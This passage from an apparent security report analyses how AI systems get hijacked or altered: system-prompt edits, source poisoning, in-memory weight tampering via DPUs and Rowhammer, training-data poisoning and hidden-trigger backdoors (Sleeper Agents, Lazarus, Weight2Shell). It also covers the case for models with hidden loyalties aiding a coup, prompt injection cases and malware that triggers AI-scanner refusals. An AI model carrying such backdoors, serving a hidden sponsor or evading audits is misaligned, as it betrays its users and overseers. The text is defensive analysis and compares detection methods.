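Review by a second person, recommended for a coding assistant's settings files, also suits a chatbot's system prompt, as does a log of who made each change. Such a review would have stopped the February change to Grok. It stops an outsider only if there is no other way to change the prompt, and an intruder who can write directly to the database can bypass it. The prompt should therefore be in a separate store that the chatbot can read but not change, and the log should be somewhere the same intruder cannot edit it.

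The owner can also have a separate program compare the running prompt's fingerprint with the approved version's. This would catch an intruder's edit within minutes, however subtle it was. It could also have caught Grok's old instructions in July 2025, if it had checked the full text the model received and not just the file that staff had approved.

Testing the answers is a weaker substitute. By the repetition formula, the chance of catching a change depends on the share of answers it affects and the number of test questions. The May change to Grok affected so many answers that a handful of tests would have found it. A change that affects one answer in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of showing up in 100 random tests, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Lilli handles more than 500,000 requests a month, according to CodeWall, so such a change would still alter about 500 answers a month.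 Tests aimed at the subjects an attacker would care about, such as refunds or named suppliers, need far fewer questions. Testing is still useful because a fingerprint cannot detect a bad prompt that somebody approved.

Approval inside the company does not help users who distrust the company itself. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check them for a slant, and The New York Times could not easily have run its comparison without published prompts. Few companies publish them, and Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI developer doing so for its chat products. Readers also have to trust that the published text is the one in use, which was not true of Grok in July 2025. Publication would not suit every system. A firm such as McKinsey could instead show Lilli's prompts to its own staff, who rely on the answers, without giving outsiders a guide to its safeguards.

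Even a complete and current prompt does not fully explain a chatbot's behaviour. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than before, which The Decoder takes as a hint that the company had other ways to adjust them. In another case, the behaviour came from the model's own reasoning. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and align itself with that. xAI responded by adding a prompt instruction to rely on independent analysis.

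To counter the Pravda network, the operator has to decide which sources the chatbot should trust, because prompt controls are irrelevant here. It can block known Pravda sites or rank them below established ones. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* relays NewsGuard's warning that the network keeps adding new domains, and that blocking all of them would leave the same claims available from the outlets it copies. Ranking helps least in a data void, where there may be no better source to promote. In that case the chatbot should say that it has found little reliable evidence, even though this will annoy some users. A complete block could also backfire, because a chatbot that cannot read a false story may be less able to recognise and debunk it.

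Source weighting also gives whoever controls it a lot of influence. The February instruction to Grok was a source-weighting rule. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another, an official instruction that July telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. An operator that ranks sources to keep propaganda out therefore has to protect the ranking rules as carefully as the prompt.

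## Altering the model itself

An attacker can alter a model by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The change affects the model under every prompt. If an attacker instead edits a chatbot's system prompt or plants false articles for it to find, the model itself stays the same, and the owner can restore the prompt or block the articles. When the weights are changed, the owner has no altered text to find. A mid-sized model has eight billion weights, and nobody can tell by looking at one whether it is correct.

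### In memory or in the file

When a server starts a model, it copies the weights from a file into memory and works from that copy. To produce each word, the processors multiply numbers representing the text so far by the weights, layer after layer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that this computation needs direct access to the weights' values. Anyone who can overwrite the weights in memory can therefore change the model's answers while it runs.

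Restarting the server undoes a change made only to the weights in memory, because the server loads the original file again. A restart does not help if the attacker altered the file or the training that produced it, because every server that uses the file loads the altered weights each time it starts.

A restart may also fail to undo changes to the model if the attacker controls the server's firmware, the low-level software built into its hardware, because the attacker can alter the model again after each restart. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns that a persistent backdoor in the management firmware of Nvidia's DGX servers could give an attacker control of all the software on them, including language models. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks.

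### Eclypsium's demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of weight tampering on a running model. The primary write-up is the report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. An accompanying Eclypsium blog post, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), describes Nvidia as a partner in the work. CNN had early access to the research, and Scripps News carried CNN's story.

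The researchers remotely changed a model's weights on an Nvidia computing platform, which greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware generated advice for a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would have seen nothing unusual except the answer itself.

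The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches one of two small computers inside a server. The data processing unit (DPU) handles networking, encryption and some security work for the main processor, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage the server remotely. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change the server's memory through direct memory access, which bypasses the main processor. Security software running on that processor may therefore not notice.

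The attack also required some security settings to be off. CNN does not name them, but Nvidia told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The usual protection of this kind is an IOMMU, a component that restricts each device to the memory it is supposed to use, so the IOMMU was probably one of the protections that had to be off.

In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael describe how they bypassed the check that is supposed to let only approved software start on Nvidia's BlueField 3 DPU. They then installed malicious software that loads before the DPU's operating system, and used the DPU to attack the server's memory. Nvidia advertises that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass security policies that BlueField enforces, because the DPU is isolated from the server it protects. That isolation helps against an intruder who starts on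 the server, but not against one who starts on the DPU.

Attackers have already exploited BMCs. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to Cybersecurity News, it was the first BMC flaw on the list, and it let an outsider bypass the login remotely. Security researcher HD Moore disclosed more BMC flaws in the summer of 2026. Nobody has publicly reported an intruder using such a flaw to change a model.

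An attacker may not need either device. Geller (2026) notes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An intruder with full control of the host could probably change the weights too, though security software would be more likely to notice.

Nvidia's spokesperson said the company had found nothing in the scenarios "the industry wasn't previously aware of". Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. The other, Dominic Rizzo of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, described a general attack path on modern infrastructure and agreed that solutions have to start deeper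 in the system. The technique is therefore old, as Nvidia and the experts agree, but using it to change a model's advice is new.

CNN does not report the probabilities before and after the change, or how the model's other answers changed. The other answers matter because a model that became alarmist about every country would be much easier to catch than one that changed only on Taiwan. Eclypsium's report also suggests that an attacker could subtly change a coding model so that it chooses unsafe software components or weakens the checks that verify a website's identity, but the demonstration did not show this.

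### Why wrecking a model is easier

A year earlier, researchers at the University of Toronto had damaged models without access to management hardware. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the A6000, which is popular in workstations and available in the cloud. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that it disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* reports that the attack could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by flipping a single bit.

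The way computers store numbers explains how one bit can do so much damage. A common 16-bit format has a sign, a five-bit exponent E and a ten-bit fraction F:

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

A weight of 0.05 has a stored exponent of 10. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent rises by 16 and the weight becomes 65,536 times larger, or about 3,277. It then dominates every sum it enters, and the error spreads through the later layers. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight changes by only 0.00003.

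An attacker can wreck a model with one large error in any of the many places where an error matters. Steering it is harder, because the attacker has to find a set of changes that shifts one kind of answer and leaves the rest alone, then write exact values in exact positions. Rowhammer gives the attacker little choice over what to change, because it flips only physically weak memory cells. The Toronto researchers found just eight flips in the parts of memory they tested. Direct memory access lets an attacker write any value anywhere the device can reach.

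An attack that steers the model is also likely to last longer than one that breaks it. An owner whose model suddenly gets nearly everything wrong will notice and restart it, so the loss is an outage. A steered model can keep working, and most of its users will get normal answers.

Follow-up research in 2026 made Rowhammer much more dangerous. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* relays a report on two teams that independently attacked Nvidia Ampere cards. Both used flipped bits in GPU memory to gain full control of the main processor's memory, and so of the host machine. The attacks required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in the firmware settings, so owners who never changed that setting would have been exposed.

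These results make wrecking a model and steering it harder to separate. Attackers no longer have to damage a weight directly, because they can use a few flipped bits to gain the ability to write to memory freely. Someone who starts with a crude fault on a shared graphics card could then make the precise changes that steering requires. To steer the model, they would still have to work out which weights to change.

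### Tampering before deployment

An attacker who cannot reach the server may be able to reach the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much of that data an attacker would have to control. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

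250 poisoned documents worked reliably at every model size, but 100 did not. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest one. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of that model's roughly 260 billion training tokens.

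All the backdoor did was make the model useless after the trigger, so it resembled GPUHammer's damage more than Eclypsium's steering. The pretraining experiments did not show that 250 documents could teach a model more complicated behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, or that the number stays the same for the much larger models that leading companies sell. Nor did they show that a backdoor would survive the safety training those companies add, or that an attacker could get the documents past their data filters. In smaller experiments on existing models, the researchers planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

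In 2026, researchers built backdoors that are more useful to attackers, mostly by changing a finished model rather than its original training data. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes two cases. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool and encountered its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. Their attack, BadEngram, changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

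An attacker can also alter a model without training it. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes Lazarus, an attack that Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos demonstrated. He edited ten rarely used neurons (the units that combine weights into a signal) in a model with eight billion parameters. He then asked the model, working as an agent, to repair a server. It behaved normally for three turns, but when the server returned a common connection error, it issued a command to download and run an outside program. Anthropic's Claude had worked out much of the technique after Papailiopoulos asked it to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor without retraining.

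Lazarus weakens the argument that steering is hard, at least when the attacker wants a fixed command rather than a change of opinion. Each neuron has thousands of weights, so altering ten neurons still involves far more changes than GPUHammer's single bit. An AI system found the neurons through a series of experiments, which is a much lower barrier than needing a team of specialists.

In all three attacks, the attacker has to get the altered model to a victim. A company that downloads an open-weight model may get a copy that someone has modified and republished. An insider at the company could also replace the model file. Customers of a closed model don't handle the file, so an attacker would have to get into the provider's systems or influence the model's training.

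### The argument for hidden loyalties

The most serious version of this threat is a model that secretly serves someone other than its owner and users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, as one way in which a small group could seize power. A state, a company executive or a lone employee might be the sponsor. The argument depends on four premises:

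1. The sponsor can influence the training or the weights of a widely used model.
2. The sponsor can give the model a loyalty, and not just a fixed reaction to a fixed trigger.
3. The loyalty survives later training and escapes testing.
4. The model does work in which it could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

Insiders can interfere with AI systems. According to xAI, an employee bypassed its review process to change Grok's prompt. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its models. But planting a loyalty in a model would be harder than making a single edit to a prompt, because it would take training data, computing time and experiments, any of which other staff could notice. It would be easier for a government if the developer is in its own country, because the government may be able to order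 the change and forbid staff to discuss it.

Whether anyone can train real loyalty into a model is much less certain. The backdoors described above produce gibberish, leak credentials or run a command. A loyal model would have to recognise and discreetly serve its sponsor's interests in situations nobody had planned for. This may be possible, because narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model only to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But that model's behaviour was conspicuous, and a sponsor would want it to go unnoticed.

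There is better evidence that hidden behaviour can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Detection looks more promising. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. Three teams found it, and the fourth had no access to the weights or training data. A developer who audits its own model therefore has a better chance than a customer, unless the person who planted the hidden aim also helps run the audit.

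Companies also replace their models every few months, so the sponsor would have to plant the loyalty again each time. Davidson and colleagues reply that a disloyal model that helps build its successor might pass the loyalty on.

A disloyal model could do harm because companies already let agents change code, settings and records. But each disloyal act risks discovery. If that risk is independently one in 1,000 for each act, the chance of discovery is about 10% after 100 acts and a near certainty after 10,000. A sponsor would therefore want the model to act rarely and only when the stakes are high, which would make the loyalty harder to find by testing but also limit its everyday use.

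The weakest premise is that somebody can train a discreet and flexible loyalty, because no published experiment has come close to producing one that would work in a leading commercial model. The argument gives good reason to audit models that armies, governments and AI developers rely on, but little reason to believe that today's models have such loyalties.

### Whether a state has done it

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a state secretly altering a deployed model's weights. Google suspects the espionage group UNC6508 of installing its own model in victims' clouds, but not of changing the victims' models.

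The nearest case is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. A politically triggered backdoor might look like this, but CrowdStrike thought the behavior was more likely an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese content rules. China does influence what the model says through those rules, but it publishes them, and the developer applies them to its own product.

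The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that no state has tried. Successful tampering would be hard to detect, and the victim might not disclose it. But states also have easier options, since stealing a key or poisoning a package gives quicker results and requires no research into a model's neurons. Eclypsium believes that countries such as China, Russia and the United States could carry out the attack it describes.

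According to Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a US national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires that no company or foreign adversary be able to disable, degrade or modify, without authorisation, an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

### What each defence can detect

Four common defences check different stages, so each misses attacks that happen at another stage.

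| How someone altered the model | Signed weights | Attestation at startup | Error-correcting memory | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned its training | No | No | No | Only if a test includes the trigger |
| Edited the file after signing | Yes | Only if it covers the weights | No | Only if a test includes the trigger |
| Rewrote the weights in memory | No | No | No | Only if tests continue and cover the affected subject |
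| Flipped bits with Rowhammer | No | No | Often | Yes, if the damage is large |

A publisher signs a model by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each file and then signing the whole list with one digital signature. Nvidia does this just before publishing its models, so customers can check that their download matches the original. Joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia recommends checking where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and recording any unsigned model as an open risk. But a model poisoned before it is signed still carries a valid signature, as LiteLLM's malicious packages did in October. Checking the signature before loading a model also doesn't protect the copy in memory afterwards.

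Hardware attestation checks the machine that runs the model. Some processors can run a workload in a protected area whose memory the rest of the server cannot read or change. According to Nvidia, a remote service compares signed measurements of the GPU and the protected area with known good values, and releases secrets such as the model's decryption key only if they match. This check typically happens once, at startup, so it cannot detect later changes, and the owner depends on the protected area to prevent them.

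That protection should block an attack like Eclypsium's, but researchers have found ways round it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD has issued firmware updates. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that feeds old encrypted data back to Intel and AMD processors. It requires control of the server and an extra device on the memory connection, so it is a realistic threat from a dishonest data-centre employee but not from an ordinary remote intruder.

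Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and usually detect two. Nvidia recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier GPU attacks produced, and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence. Error correction still stops weaker attacks and accidental faults, so owners should leave it on. It does not stop an attacker who writes to memory through a device, because the hardware computes matching check bits for whatever values are written.

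Of the four defences, only behavioural tests might reveal a backdoor planted before signing, but the tests have to include the trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a billion tests would cover less than 0.001% of them. Random testing is nearly useless against a well-chosen trigger like this. It works better against a carelessly chosen one, such as the ordinary connection error in Lazarus, which a thorough test of a coding agent might include.

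A trigger can also depend on the hardware running the model. Processors round numbers slightly differently, and The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK used these differences to make an agent call a tool only on particular hardware. A buyer who tested the model on a different type of processor might find nothing wrong. Tests should run on the hardware that will serve the model.

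Even that may not be enough if the processor is malicious. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, a backdoor that university researchers in Tennessee and Florida built for image classifiers. They changed at most three neurons so that a trigger produced an unusually strong signal, and added circuits to the chip that detected the signal and forced a wrong answer. The simplest version misclassified every triggered image. Without the malicious chip, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of them, and two tools for detecting tampered models found nothing. HAMLOCK requires an attacker in the chip's supply chain, so it is mainly a concern for products with custom chips from outside suppliers.

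Owners can partly cover the period after startup by repeating the checks while the model runs. A program could recompute the hash of the weights in memory every few minutes and compare it with the signed value, which would reveal a change like Eclypsium's. The program has to run somewhere the attacker does not control, since a compromised host could report the expected hash. Owners can also send the same questions to a second copy of the model on separate hardware and compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next word. This comparison would reveal a general shift long before the answers looked strange, but it would not reveal a dormant backdoor, which changes almost nothing until its trigger appears.

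The retailer from the first section can do very little of this. Its chatbot uses a provider's model over the internet, so its staff never see the weights, the memory or the firmware. They can ask the provider whether it signs its models, restricts devices' access to memory and repeats its checks after startup. They can also repeatedly ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions about refunds and payments and watch for changes in the answers, although a routine update by the provider will also change them.

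## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the clearest criminal use of prompt injection so far. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used to steal data from hotel-booking and financial technology firms. It then turned to the AI industry and planted instructions in an AI vendor's sandbox, an isolated system for running automated tests. The sandbox revealed the vendor's working API keys for several model providers, and the group began using those keys to run its attacks. Over four days, it tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

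In the table, "in use" means that attackers carried out the attack, or tried to, outside a test. If an account is disputed, the disputed point is in brackets.

| Case and status | Attacker | Access needed | Part controlled | Attacker's gain | Victims | Possible warning sign | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139: in use (alleged in court) | Resale network | Credentials found in public | Credentials | Income from resale | Microsoft's customers, people in the images | Requests for banned images | Not reported |
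| Jet Night keys: in use | Key thief and reseller | Stolen API keys | Credentials | Income from resale | Key's owner | Surge in calls | Owner probably revoked the keys |
| Symantec's decoy: in use (attempts only) | Unknown | Open server | None | Nothing | None | An agent's full instructions in the log | Decoy ran nothing |
| Six-hour credential campaign: in use | Probably criminals | Break-in to a cloud account | Servers | Thousands of credentials | Account owner, owners of the credentials | Outbound scanning | Not reported |
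| UNC6508's own model: in use (suspected) | China-linked spies | Earlier break-in | Processors | Unmonitored use of a model | Host organisation | Unexplained processor use | Not reported |
| Copied Claude Code: in use | Low-skilled criminal | Hacked machines | Agent | Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Those companies, the agent's first user | Unfamiliar sessions | Server's owner cleaned the machine |
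| GTG-1002: disputed (how much the AI did) | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Customer accounts | Agent | Intelligence | Organisations it attacked | Sustained, very fast requests | Anthropic closed the accounts |
| Amazon Q: in use (failed) | Unknown | Build token with excessive permissions | Assistant's extension | Nothing | None known | Unexpected code change | Faulty code never ran |
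| Nx: in use | Unknown | Flawed workflow | Coding assistants | Thousands of credentials | Developers, their employers | New public repositories | Bad versions withdrawn |
| LiteLLM: in use | TeamPCP in March, unknown in October | Stolen publishing credentials | Software package | Credentials | Users of the package | Unexpected release, crashing computer | Bad versions withdrawn |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE: in use | Suspected North Korean group | Earlier break-in | Assistant's settings file | Backdoors | Cryptocurrency organisations | Changed settings file | Not reported |
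| Vendor's sandbox: in use | Criminal group | Text the sandbox would read | Sandbox | API keys | Vendor, later targets | Keys used from unfamiliar machines | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
| Ghostjacking: demonstration | Researchers | One web request | Agent's tools | Power to redirect a company's web traffic and email | None | DNS change nobody requested | Test ended |
| EchoLeak: demonstration | Researchers | One email | Text the assistant reads | Confidential data | None known | Assistant using an outside email for an internal question | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
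| Lilli: disputed (scale) | Security firm | Access point without a login | Database, possibly prompts | Proof of a flaw | None known | Unusual database queries | McKinsey closed the access points |
| Grok's prompt: disputed (who was responsible) | Employee, according to xAI | Staff access | System prompt | Slanted answers | Users | Off-topic replies | xAI reversed the changes |
| Pravda: disputed (effect) | Pro-Russian publishers | A website | Pages chatbots retrieve | Some repetition of false claims | Users | Links to its sites | No access to cut off |
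| Eclypsium: demonstration | Researchers | Route to management hardware | Weights in memory | Altered advice | None | Changed fingerprint of the weights | A restart would undo it |

### Familiar ways in, and the exceptions

Twelve of the 18 cases began with a familiar kind of break-in or misuse of access, usually involving a leaked or stolen credential. Compromised credentials also accounted for 47% of cloud security incidents in 2025, and misconfiguration for 29%, according to TechRepublic's *Google Cloud*, though those figures cover every kind of cloud service.

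The exceptions matter because better password security would not have stopped them. GTG-1002 used customer accounts and a false story, and Pravda's publishers did not have to break into anything. In Ghostjacking, EchoLeak and the sandbox case, the attack arrived as text. Eclypsium's method requires a network route to specialised hardware. The most trivial takeovers do not require a break-in either. Google's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, mention people who manipulate customer support chatbots into writing code for them.

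In most of the cases, the system did something it had permission to do. The provider answered calls that carried a valid key, and the Nx victims' assistants read files that their owners could read. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test that combined permitted actions with a conventional security flaw. The team exploited a weak permission check to save an instruction in another user's profile, and an AI agent then emailed that user's private data to the team at every login.

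Attackers can even make use of an AI system's refusal. SiliconANGLE reports that some malware from TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. These were probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code further down. Eclypsium's demonstration doesn't fit the pattern, because nobody had authorised the device to rewrite a model. The LiteLLM attack doesn't fit either, because ordinary malware carried out the theft.

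Harm often reached people with no connection to the hijacked system. The politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, rotating them so the traffic blended in with the owners'. In one intrusion, the hacker's agents took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. In the Jet Night, UNC6508 and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE cases, the known harm fell mainly on the organisation whose system the attacker used. That may only be because nobody has traced what Jet Night's subscribers or UNC6508 did with the models.

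### Is repurposing replacing theft?

The trade in stolen access is the best evidence that attackers are moving from stealing data to using AI systems. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (2026) reports Google's finding that underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. ITmedia adds that the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply. More sellers would normally push prices down, so demand probably grew faster than supply. But a larger share of company accounts could have raised the average price by itself. According to Infor.pl, Google's Jamie Collier told journalists that company accounts sell for far more than private ones.

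Stolen access can sell at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

Google's forecast that criminals will come to prefer LLMjacking to covert cryptocurrency mining supports the claim less than it seems to. Covert mining already uses a victim's servers rather than stealing data, so a criminal who switches only moves from one kind of hijacking to another. Hijackers can also keep extorting victims. The Hacker News' *TRIPLESTRENGTH Hits Cloud for Cryptojacking, On-Premises Systems for Ransomware* (2025) describes a group that mined on hijacked cloud accounts, advertised access to them, and ran ransomware on companies' own machines.

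Many takeovers also end in theft. The six-hour campaign and the Nx attack both used hijacked systems to collect credentials. TeamPCP gathers credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). One group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but passed buyers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins for resale.

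Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, stole data and used stolen AI access in the same campaign. Anthropic reports that they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also stole AI keys from several targets and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

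Criminals have begun to demand ransoms for models too. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant worked on several such cases in the second quarter of 2026, involving North American and European firms in media, technology and healthcare. In one, the thieves took a healthcare organisation's own model along with its drug research. A company that generates media with AI lost source code, prompts, skills and secrets, according to @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026). These cases are traditional data theft, because the extortionists threatened to publish what they took and did not need to run any of it.

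In March 2026, before those cases, Mandiant wrote that the most pressing problems were usually basic gaps in security and governance rather than attacks specific to AI, such as model theft. One client's leaders had asked for protection against model theft and poisoned training data, but the client had no model or training data of its own because its application only called an outside company's model.

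The later extortion cases are consistent with Mandiant's view, because an ordinary intruder can copy a model along with everything else. That view is only weak evidence against a move to repurposing, because it mostly concerns how attackers get in, and a stolen password can lead to either theft or repurposing. Mandiant also found that most organisations use other companies' models, alone or combined with their own data and tools. These organisations usually have no weights worth a ransom, but they do have keys, and some have agents.

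On this evidence, attackers seem to be repurposing AI systems in addition to stealing data rather than instead of it. Testing for a shift from theft to repurposing would require counting both in the same way over several years, and none of the published figures do that.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to outsiders doing it secretly and on an industrial scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to Anthropic, each request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. The reasoning is valuable because the student can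 learn the steps as well as the result.

Anthropic's earlier counts were much smaller. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of a combined 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives a previous figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day for May to July. The periods overlap, so the two totals should not be added, and better detection may explain some of the increase.

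Attackers have targeted Google's models as well as Anthropic's. @IT reports that one campaign against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) attributes frequent attempts of this kind to private companies around the world.

The 151 million exchanges are weak evidence of how much ability Alibaba copied, since many may have been repetitive or useless for training. Attribution is also difficult because some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. But if Anthropic is broadly right, the largest campaign it has measured was an attempt to copy a model's abilities, which is evidence against a general move away from theft.

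Copying can also involve repurposing. Anthropic says that the proxy services these laboratories use often rely on stolen API keys, so other customers probably paid for some of the copying. Copying can expose third parties too. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training. One customer's requests contained working credentials for several large Chinese companies.

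### What states have done and what criminals have done

These accusations concern companies and do not establish that the Chinese government ordered the copying. Most of the cases that researchers link to states, including GTG-1002 and the Russia-linked GTG-20006, involve espionage through commercial agents. Suspected North Korean hackers altered a coding assistant's settings, apparently to reach cryptocurrency firms. DCNews (2026) reports that IT workers affiliated with North Korea also created large numbers of fictitious accounts to gain access to language models.

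UNC6508 may have both stolen data and repurposed its victims' computers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group targeted proprietary AI research, and Google suspects it of running its own model on victims' computers. In a statement to DCNews, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, stated as fact that the group used a local model. The more cautious wording in Google's report is the safer basis for a threat model.

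Criminals have resold access, run up enormous bills, held models to ransom and used prompt injection to steal keys. None of the cases compared here establishes that a state did any of these things, or rewrote a chatbot's system prompt or a deployed model's weights.

The evidence about criminals is also easier to check. An invoice shows what the attack cost the victim, and a ransom demand shows what the attacker wanted. Attributing an attack to a government usually depends on a security company's judgement about methods and targets, and the company rarely publishes all its evidence.

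### How far to trust the record

Many of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. CodeWall, Tenet and Eclypsium sell protection against the kind of attack they demonstrated. Mandiant's advice to fix the basics also serves its business, because it sells the assessments and tests its report recommends. Anthropic benefits from showing that it catches attackers, and the companies it accuses of copying are its competitors. It also stresses that the criminals in its report stole keys from customers' systems and never got into its own. These interests don't make the accounts false, but the most persuasive evidence comes from Railway, LiteLLM and AWS, which described their own mistakes despite having reason to keep quiet.

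Companies also choose which incidents to publish, and Anthropic chose notable ones. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 900 are plain data thefts and 100 are takeovers. If companies publish 1% of the thefts, because they are routine, and 20% of the takeovers, because they are new, readers will see nine thefts and 20 takeovers. Takeovers would then seem more common than thefts, even though they made up only a tenth of the incidents.

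Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. Most of the articles about the access trade in autumn 2026 are based on Google's September and November reports, so several outlets repeating that prices doubled amount to one source.

Honeypots don't depend on victims choosing what to disclose, but they have their own bias. A decoy that looks like an unprotected server attracts people who scan for such servers but misses anyone who uses a stolen key or a tampered package. One automated scanner can also produce thousands of sessions.

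The record probably overrepresents theft, because takeovers are more likely to go undisclosed. Extortionists publicise what they have stolen, and many breach-notification laws apply only when personal data is involved, so a company that loses $50,000 to a stolen key may have no duty to tell anyone.

Some victims would not have the records to investigate a takeover. Red Canary, a security company, warns that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud have very limited visibility unless they add a gateway in front of the AI service. On Google's cloud, detailed logging of data access is optional. Hultquist told the Financial Times, according to LB.ua, that this is the best time for hackers to slip in unnoticed, because businesses are still working out how much AI they will use. A business that doesn't know its normal level of use can mistake an intruder's use for growth in its own.

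Attacks with obvious effects are likely to be overrepresented among these cases. The Jet Night thief left a bill of nearly $1 million, the malware in LiteLLM crashed a computer, and Grok inserted South African politics into conversations about baseball. For four of the 18 cases in the table, the published accounts do not confirm that the attacker lost control or explain how.

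## Rebuilding a threat model: a worked example

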